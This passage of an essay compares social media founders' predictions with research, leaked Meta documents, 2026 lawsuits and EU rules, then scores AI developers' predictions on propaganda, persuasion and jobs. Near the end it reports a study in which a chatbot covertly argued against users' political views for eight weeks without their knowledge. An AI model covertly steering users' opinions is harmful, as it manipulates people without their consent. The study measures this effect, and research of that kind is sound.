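Confessions like these also flatter the people who make them, because an engineer who confesses to hacking the human mind is claiming an extraordinary skill. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this sort of criticism "criti-hype", because it repeats a company's exaggerated claims about its power but presents that power as bad instead of good. Raskin, for instance, told the BBC that companies were sprinkling "behavioral cocaine" over their products, as reported in BGR's *Insiders Say They Designed Social Media To Be 'Behavioral Cocaine'*. In an opinion piece, *The myth of social-media addiction*, Dinsmore (2018) accepts that companies try to keep people online but doubts that the result is addiction.

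The best measurement lies between these views. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid randomly chosen Americans to use their phones less and let others set limits for themselves. People paid to cut down kept using social media less after the payments stopped, so part of their earlier use was habit. Many of those who could set limits did so, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to. The economists estimated that poor self-control accounts for 31 percent of the time people spend on social media, which is a large share, though people apparently choose the rest.

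### Effects on mood

In a deactivation study, randomly chosen people stop using a service for a time and researchers compare them with people who continue. Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues ran the best-known one before the November 2018 US elections and published it as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited about 2,700 Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to give it up for four weeks. From those who would accept about $100, they chose a random group and paid them to stay off Facebook for that time.

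The people who stopped using Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of 100 people to about 54th from the bottom. The researchers put this at 25 to 40 percent of the typical effect of psychological treatments such as therapy. Several weeks after the experiment, the people who had stopped were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

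A much larger study, of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, followed before the 2020 election. In 2025, Allcott, Gentzkow and a team that included researchers at Meta, which owns both services, reported its effects on mood. They had paid about a quarter of participants to stay away for six weeks, and the rest to stay away for only the first week. The improvements in happiness, anxiety and depression were even smaller than in 2018. Leaving Facebook seemed to help mainly people over 35, and leaving Instagram mainly women under 25. These differences are less certain because the team looked for them only after seeing the main results.

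In both experiments, people left while most of their friends stayed. Someone who quits alone may feel left out, which could hide some of the benefit of a world without the service. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided this problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) by studying Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Facebook opened at one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, so whole campuses gained access at once. The researchers used a national student health survey to compare changes in mental health at colleges that had just gained Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it.

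Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived at their college, about 22 percent of the average effect of losing a job on mental health. The harm seemed to come from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Colleges that got Facebook early were more selective than those that got it later, so the method depends on assuming that mental health would have followed similar trends at both without Facebook.

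| Study | What changed | Effect in standard deviations | New position of someone who started at the middle of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 better | 54th |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Six weeks without Facebook, compared with one | 0.060 better | 52nd |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Six weeks without Instagram, compared with one | 0.041 better | 52nd |
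| Braghieri and colleagues (2022) | Facebook opened at a student's college | 0.085 worse | 47th |

All four effects are small and point towards harm from social media. Castelo and colleagues found an improvement about five times as large as any of them, but their participants gave up all mobile internet, not only social media. The college study is hard to reconcile with Parker's account, because most of those students joined a Facebook with no like button and no news feed. Profiles and photographs were apparently enough to start students comparing themselves with others.

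None of these studies tested young teenagers, the group the public worries about most. Parker said "God only knows" what social media was doing to children's brains, and experiments on adults cannot show this.

### Effects on political division

Zuckerberg expected sharing to help people understand each other, while many of his critics blame Facebook for dividing the United States. In the 2018 deactivation study, people who left Facebook became less extreme on political issues but also knew less about the news. A combined measure of polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but their dislike of the other party did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

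The larger 2020 study found effects close to zero on both disagreement about issues and dislike of the other side. Its sample was big enough to detect much smaller changes than the earlier study could. The results may differ because of the election, since most voters had already formed strong opinions about Trump by autumn 2020.

Other teams of academics worked with Meta to test particular parts of the service during the same election. They published three experiments in July 2023, each of which changed what more than 20,000 consenting users saw for about three months:

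- Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual feeds on Facebook and Instagram, in which software chooses the order of posts, with the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both services and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources.
- In another experiment, Guess and colleagues removed posts that people's friends had reshared on Facebook. Users saw less political news, much less of it from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events.
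- Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the amount that Facebook users saw from like-minded people, pages and groups by about a third.

None of these changes had a measurable effect on polarisation. Resharing did spread untrustworthy material, as Wetherell had feared, but removing reshared posts for three months did not change users' political attitudes. The experiment did not measure harassment, which had been his first concern.

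Nyhan's team also found that the typical American adult on Facebook got about half of all content from like-minded sources and about 15 percent from sources on the other side. Most of the rest came from neither. Zuckerberg was right that users would come across different views, but they saw far more from like-minded sources.

The academics had the final say over what they published, but Meta controlled the data and the service. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes around the election that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The comparison groups saw this altered feed, so the study of newest-first feeds may have made the normal software look better than it was.

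In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that did not need the company's permission because they used their own browser extension to reorder posts. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, the extension showed about 1,250 volunteers either more or less hostile and antidemocratic political content. Those who saw more of it felt colder toward the other party, and those who saw less felt warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was again small, but it shows that the order of posts can influence how people feel about their political opponents.

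Whether social media is a major cause of political division is still disputed. Experiments that last for weeks cannot show what it did to politics over fifteen years, during which politicians and newspapers also changed what they said to attract attention. Some longer-term evidence suggests that it is not a major cause. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet least.

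### Participation and protest

The evidence for Zuckerberg's prediction about political participation is better. On the day of the 2010 US elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. A small random group saw no reminder. Robert Bond and colleagues checked public voting records and found that people who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than that group. The effect on each person was tiny, but the researchers estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends who were influenced indirectly.

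Ordinary use of the services seems to affect voting less than such a reminder does. In the 2020 deactivation study, people who left Facebook or Instagram took part in politics less, but the drop was mainly in online activity. Leaving had almost no effect on whether they voted.

The best evidence on protest comes from Russia. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a social network similar to Facebook, during the 2011 protests over election fraud. VK had spread first among people who attended university in St Petersburg with its founder, so cities that happened to have more students there at the time gained users earlier. The researchers estimated that a 10 percent increase in a city's VK users raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points. VK also increased support for the government. Both findings fit Ghonim's experience, since VK helped people gather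 but did not ensure that their side would win.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2023), by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, covers 496 studies. Digital media use was associated with greater political participation and more exposure to news, especially in authoritarian countries and new democracies. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions, more support for populists and more polarisation, especially in established democracies.

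The review counts how many studies point in each direction and does not calculate an average effect, so it does not show how large these changes are. Most of the studies were correlational, so they do not establish cause. For example, distrust of politicians may lead people to spend more time online. The smaller group of studies designed to identify causes mostly supported the same conclusions about participation and trust.

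### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Type | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more people will make their voices heard (Zuckerberg) | Use | Right | Billions of people post online |
| More businesses will use Facebook to talk to customers (Zuckerberg) | Use | Right | Four million had pages in 2012, and more than 70 million small businesses used Facebook by 2018 |
| People will come across more diverse perspectives (Zuckerberg) | Use | Partly right | They see opposing views, but far more from people who agree with them |
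| People will have more and stronger relationships (Zuckerberg) | Use plus social change | Too vague to score | No measure of strength |
| Governments will become more responsive to all their people (Zuckerberg) | Use plus social change | Wrong | Political freedom has declined worldwide, and many governments use social media for propaganda |
| Leaders who defend the right to share information will emerge in all countries (Zuckerberg) | Social change | Wrong | China, Russia and Iran block Facebook |
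| Open exchange of information can have a positive global impact (Stone and Macgillivray) | Social change | Too vague to score | "Can" allows any outcome |
| The internet is enough to free a society (Ghonim) | Social change | Wrong | Egypt has been under authoritarian rule since 2013 |
| A like button will replace repetitive comments (Pearlman) | Use | Right | People click instead of writing "I like this" |
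| A retweet button will help under-represented people to be heard (Wetherell) | Use | Partly right | It spread their messages, but also harassment against them |
| People will stay longer if pages never end (Varma) | Use | Right | Most social media services now use endless scrolling |

People also find social media useful, as its founders expected. In the 2018 study, the typical participant wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. But many felt happier after they stopped using it, so the amount they wanted does not prove that Facebook made them better off.

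Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found another reason for caution when they asked American college students similar questions. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. The equivalent figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. The students valued TikTok partly because they did not want to miss what their friends were doing.

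The failure of the predictions about governments was foreseen but dismissed. In *The Net Delusion*, published a few weeks before Mubarak fell, the writer Evgeny Morozov warned that authoritarian governments would use the internet for propaganda and surveillance. The misuse of the retweet is more likely to have been unforeseen. In the BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'*, Wetherell says that nobody at Twitter anticipated how the button would change people's behaviour. He was recalling this ten years later, and only Twitter's internal records from 2009 could confirm it.

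## What platform companies knew and what they published

Twitter has kept its records from 2009 private, but many of Facebook's have come out. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave reporters and US regulators thousands of pages of internal documents, and lawyers suing the company have since obtained many more. Outsiders can now compare what Facebook, now called Meta, told the public about its effects with what its staff told each other. This makes the company's assessments the closest precedent for the ones AI developers publish about their own systems.

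### The 2018 change to the news feed

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses, brands and news organisations. Mosseri (2018), who was head of the feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that it would be "less about consuming media in isolation". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), one of Zuckerberg's reasons was research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. This prediction looked more credible because it included a disadvantage for Facebook, which few builders include in their hopeful predictions.

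Some evidence also supported the prediction. In 2016 Moira Burke, a researcher at Facebook, and Robert Kraut, who had studied the families in Pittsburgh, reported that people's well-being tended to improve when close friends wrote to them personally, but they found no such association for likes.

Facebook's new measure, "meaningful social interactions", counted observable activity because software cannot measure whether a conversation does anyone good. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that the measure gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account how well the people knew each other. According to details obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021), a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. The feed then favoured posts with high predicted scores.

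Under the formula, a photograph of a new baby that got 100 likes and no comments would score 100 points. A post about immigration that got 20 likes and started an argument of 20 long comments would score 620, before any adjustment for how close the people were. Burke and Kraut had found a benefit in personal messages from close friends, but the formula rewarded long comments of every kind, including insults.

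Facebook's researchers soon noticed that publishers and political parties were rewriting their posts to provoke outrage. They concluded that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", as quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). In a 2019 internal report, they wrote that parties in Europe, India and Taiwan had complained that the change to the News Feed "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative.

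Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, made a similar complaint in an email to Facebook. The Wall Street Journal pointed out that his company depended on the feed for readers. Politicians also had a motive, since they would rather blame software than themselves for negative campaigning. Facebook's staff had neither motive, but they made the same complaint to the company.

The public explanation also left out that people had been commenting and posting less during 2017. CNN Business reports that Facebook designed the new measure quickly that December to reverse the decline. According to Newser, when staff later proposed ways to reduce the harm, Zuckerberg resisted some of them because he feared that people would interact less.

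Facebook defended the change by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, as Fox Business reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is true, but it responds to the accusation that the change had divided the country. Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the change was making Facebook an angrier place.

Judging by the documents, the prediction about well-being seems to have been wrong, although most of the published extracts concern the posts people saw rather than how they felt. Staff were reporting the side effect by 2019, but the company did not disclose it, and the public learned of it through a leak in September 2021.

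### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers, monks and politicians had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook for years. In 2018 UN investigators called Facebook "a useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate.

Facebook then commissioned a human rights impact assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR's staff interviewed about 60 people during two visits to Myanmar. They recommended that Facebook enforce its rules more strictly, employ more staff who understood the country, regularly report figures on hate speech there and prepare early for the 2020 election. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence.

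Most of this advice was sensible, but it came several years late. Reuters reported in 2018 that Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, had warned a Facebook vice president about hate speech in Myanmar in November 2013. In July 2014 two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook. In early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. That May, David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the company risked playing the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Facebook brought Free Basics, its free internet app, to Myanmar in 2016, after these warnings.

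The violence therefore counts as foreseen but dismissed. BSR could have written much of its report in 2014, after the riots showed how a rumour on Facebook could lead to deaths.

BSR's assessment also included no estimate of how far Facebook's ranking of posts had helped the hatred to spread, which would have required data that only Facebook had. Facebook published the whole report. It later commissioned a similar assessment of India from a law firm, Foley Hoag, but published only a short summary in 2022. The lawyers had not examined accusations that Facebook enforced its rules with a political bias in India, although this was one of the main complaints against the company there.

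### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with Nielsen, a survey company, on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported "lower feelings of depression ...", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The words come from an internal document that lawyers for American school districts quoted in a court filing, which became public in November 2025.

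The lawyers allege that Meta stopped further work because it disliked the findings, and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

Meta replied that it had stopped the study, which it described as a pilot, because the method was flawed and did not account for participants' expectations. It said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left, which would not show that Facebook had made them feel worse.

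This is a reasonable scientific objection, as it was for the trial that blocked mobile internet. But it applies to every deactivation study, and independent economists have published such studies and openly discussed the problem. Meta could have done the same, or paid for a better test.

Both sides agree that the study took place, produced an unfavourable result and was stopped by Meta without being published, but they disagree about why Meta stopped it. When the filing appeared, the underlying documents were still sealed and Meta was asking the court to strike them, so outsiders could read only the sentences the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen. The extracts that reporters quoted don't include the number of participants or the size of the effect.

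The filing's most serious claim is that Meta misled Congress by saying it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Project Mercury on its own is weak support for that claim, because the quoted result is about people who left Facebook. Meta could have known that result and still lacked a figure for girls on Instagram. However, Meta would have been far more candid if it had mentioned the study.

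Outside academics decided what the team behind the larger 2020 deactivation study published, but nobody outside Meta had any say over Project Mercury.

### The verdicts and the settlement

By 2026 thousands of families, school districts and states were suing social media companies. Section 230, a US law, generally protects these companies from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs focused on how the companies had designed and described their services.

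| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Companies' response |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | 25 March: jury awards $6 million | Both deny liability and have appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta | 24 March: jury sets $375 million in penalties. 6 August: judge orders a further $567 million | Meta said it would appeal the August ruling |
| Most other states against Meta | 26 August: settlement of up to about $18 billion | Meta admitted no wrongdoing |

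The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). That comes to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google, which owns YouTube. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and Google appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

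In New Mexico the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation. The judge then ruled, in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), that Meta had created a public nuisance, as a factory does when it pollutes the air. Most of the $567 million is for treating young people. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. But he did not order changes to endless scrolling, autoplay or the recommendation software, partly because that might violate Section 230 or the constitutional protection of speech, and partly because Meta's competitors would have kept theirs. Meta has no deadline for introducing the new features, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for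 Meta*.

The settlement covers every state except New Mexico and Florida, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Accounts of its value differ because part of the money is conditional. The states will receive between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether Meta's rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Meta's figure is $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate award to Texas (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta will pay over ten years. A federal judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

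Under the agreement, users under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube adopt comparable terms, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform and the night-time block grows to nine hours. Meta must also hide the number of likes from these users and offer them a non-personalised feed. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the company must accept an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the states, and it must not make misleading statements about its safety features.

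### What the courts could and could not establish

These outcomes are better evidence that Meta kept quiet about risks than that its services damaged young people's mental health. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the suffering of one woman, whose medical records also described abuse at home. Their verdict cannot show how many other teenagers social media has harmed, or by how much.

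The New Mexico jurors had to assess disclosure of risks rather than harm to mental health. The judge told them to count the people under 18 who used Meta's services because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known.

The judge did address causation. He accepted an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, that 21 percent of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Ward reviewed earlier research, but he based his figures for the state on a 2023 survey of students, adjusting for other influences that the survey covered. It is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. The estimate also implies much larger effects than the small ones that experiments have found in adults,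 though teenagers may well be more vulnerable.

Meta's expert witnesses argued that scientific studies had not definitively shown that social media causes such harm. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together, including the experience of teachers and doctors. He also noted that three of the witnesses did not regularly treat patients, which has little bearing on whether a study can identify a cause. But a civil court, unlike a scientist, has to reach a decision on the evidence it has, and under New Mexico's rules a cause "need not be the only explanation" for an injury.

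Courts are much better placed to judge what companies disclosed, because they can order a company to hand over its papers and compare them with its public statements. In an August 2022 presentation, Meta's staff reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used it when most people would be asleep. A 2018 internal report had described autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". In 2019, staff found that teenagers made up 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to adults it had identified as groomers.

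Meanwhile Meta was publishing regular reports on how much of the material on its services broke its rules. The judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found these reports inadequate. They were hard to find, and an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that they measured Meta's ability to detect violations rather than how often young people encountered problems. The reports also covered only material that broke the rules, so even a perfectly accurate one would leave out a 14-year-old who watches harmless videos until 3 a.m.

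The evidence on disclosure is also limited, because lawyers for the states and families picked the most damaging documents from a very large collection, and a higher court may overturn the decisions. But the finding that Meta knew much more about compulsive use than it told parents rests on the company's own figures. It is the clearest case of "known and not disclosed" so far in the history of these technologies.

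The settlement adds very little evidence on either question, because no jury reached a verdict. Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. The settlement's $17 billion over ten years is about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. A company that expected to win might still pay that to remove the risk. Settling also ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify.

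### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

American courts examined Meta's knowledge years after the event. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their services' risks every year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

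The law requires each assessment to cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and a broad group of harms that includes those to children and to mental health. Each assessment must consider the design of the service as well as what users post. But the company sets most of the questions within those subjects, and it decides how to measure each risk, how serious it is and which safeguards are sufficient. The assessments are therefore less independent than they appear from the law's long list of subjects, though a company that chose its own subjects might have left out children's sleep.

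An outside auditor then checks whether the company has met its duties. The company chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting firm, and supplies the benchmarks the company used to judge its own compliance. In the first round, some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, including several of the most disputed ones. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a process for assessing harm to teenagers without finding out whether the company's conclusions were correct.

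The first assessments were due in 2023, but the public could not read them until late November 2024. Companies may publish after the audit and may remove confidential information. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first assessments in 2025 and found that companies had written a lot about harmful posts and much less about risks from their own designs, such as recommendation software. Few companies gave figures that would let a reader judge whether their safeguards worked. Meta's reports on rule-breaking content also lacked such figures.

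The Commission has had more effect through its own investigations. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching and liking videos, without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened a case, and within four months TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications could harm its users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding.

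A yearly duty to assess and publish would still have made Project Mercury's findings harder to hide. A company that stopped such a study in Europe would soon have to write about mental health or risk a fine, and it would take a legal risk by leaving out what it had learned. But the law cannot make a company run the study, and the assessment is easier to write without evidence of harm.

### What outsiders can see

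Researchers need data to check a company's assessment, and several companies have made it harder to get. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. In 2023 Twitter ended the free access to data that thousands of academic studies had relied on, and began charging more for large amounts of data than most universities could pay.

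In 2016 Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts were spreading. Journalists used it to show which political posts were getting the most reactions, which embarrassed the company. Meta closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains some information that CrowdTangle lacked, including how many people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations do not qualify.

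Cambridge Analytica got its data from a researcher's quiz, so platforms have reason to be cautious about sharing users' private data with researchers. Privacy is a much weaker reason to restrict access to posts that anyone can already read.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to such public data, and the Commission has begun to enforce it. In October 2025 it reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Since late October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to study the risks the law covers. A national regulator decides on each request, though the company can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. This could eventually let outsiders check the claims in a company's risk assessment against its internal records.

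The New Mexico judge went further by ordering Meta to keep its Content Library open for five years and letting university research boards, instead of Meta, decide who is qualified to use it and which research is worth doing.

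## What AI developers have predicted so far

AI developers began publishing warnings about their own products much earlier than the platform companies did. In a February 2019 post, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a program that could write text and explained why it would not release the full version. Since then, executives at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have predicted how AI would affect propaganda, jobs, disease and economic growth.

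Many of these predictions contain "could" or "may". Such wording is usually too vague to score, as in Negroponte's remark about the nation-state, but AI developers hedge so often that excluding all hedged predictions would leave little to examine. A hedged prediction therefore gets an ordinary mark here if the developer also gave a deadline or a figure, or acted on the prediction by delaying a product or running a study. Predictions that are not yet due get a new mark, *open*.

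### GPT-2 and propaganda

The program, GPT-2, was a language model, which learns to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed harmful uses the company's researchers could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam. The researchers released only a much smaller version of the model, calling this an experiment and saying they were not sure it was the right decision. One of the researchers was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

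OpenAI knew that other researchers could copy GPT-2 and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. It released larger versions in stages so people could study the effects of each before the next came out. In August 2019 two computer scientists who had studied at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, and OpenAI released the original in November. A follow-up report that OpenAI revised the same month discussed the risks and benefits of staged release and recommended that developers coordinate their decisions about publication.

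By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", possibly because the model wasn't good enough. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time. Withholding the model can't explain the lack of misuse, since a copy had been public for months.

The predicted misuse came later, with better models. Ben Nimmo, who investigates propaganda campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better, but did not help with their main problem, getting credible-looking material in front of people.

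Most of the campaigns OpenAI has described since then fit that account. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised to measure how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. The scale runs from Category One, for material that stays on one platform, to Category Six, for campaigns that lead to a change of policy or a call for violence. OpenAI put a group of accounts posting about technology and tariffs in Category One. A Russian campaign built around a fake research institute reached "relatively small audiences", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

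*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises two more ambitious campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, but their social media comments got few likes or replies.

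OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five, the first time it had given that rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But AI writing contributed little to the campaign's success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and the centre's local staff seem to have produced much of its published research themselves. OpenAI's investigators thought the Russian and Iranian campaigns both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

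This evidence is incomplete because OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT but not how they use competitors' models or models that run on a propagandist's own computer. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its product made little difference. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can make foreign propaganda better and more plentiful, but considers it an open question whether this propaganda changes public opinion.

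The 2019 prediction was therefore right about use. OpenAI was also right about the good uses it expected, including writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents. It did not mention students' homework or companionship, two uses that people have argued about ever since.

### Persuasion

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and said this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

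OpenAI's tests did not support him at first. In August 2024, the company reported that articles by its GPT-4o model were no more persuasive overall than articles by people, though the model's articles did better in three of twelve cases. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities it tracks under its main safety policy.

The best test so far supports the first part of his prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Some chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI systems still persuaded more people, and raised more than three times as much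 for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising company.

The advantage seems to come from speed, since after coaching the experts could match an AI that had to reply as slowly and briefly as a person. Altman's word "superhuman" is fair for written conversation, where an AI can produce a page of relevant facts in seconds, but the experiments did not test speeches or in-person conversations.

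A laboratory study can show how persuasive a chatbot is when someone agrees to argue with it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then divided the participants at random into three groups for eight weeks:

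- One group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion.
- A second group had an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- A third group had an ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On the earlier scale, the hidden persuasion would move someone in the middle of 100 people to 51st, and the open conversation would move them to 64th. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

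The hidden arguments failed partly because they were rare. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income, a topic that comes up naturally in talk about work and money, but people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen an argument about basic income, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to every participant's chatbot. Even then, 40 percent never saw one. The effect on those who did was only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark persuades much less than a long argument.

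People in the first group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which suggests that a company would lose customers by trying this. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive and continue doing this for years.

Altman's claim about AI's persuasive ability was right. His prediction of "very strange outcomes" is too vague to score, and the eight-week experiment suggests that superhuman persuasion does not necessarily have superhuman effects. By October 2025 he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

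### Entry-level jobs

The most specific prediction of harm came from Amodei. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He hedged with "could", but also said that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen". The five years end in May 2030, just under three and a half years from now.

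The national figures show little sign of it so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, slightly lower than when he spoke. For the rate to reach 10 percent by the deadline, the number of unemployed Americans would have to grow by about ten million, or roughly 240,000 a month. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects most (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

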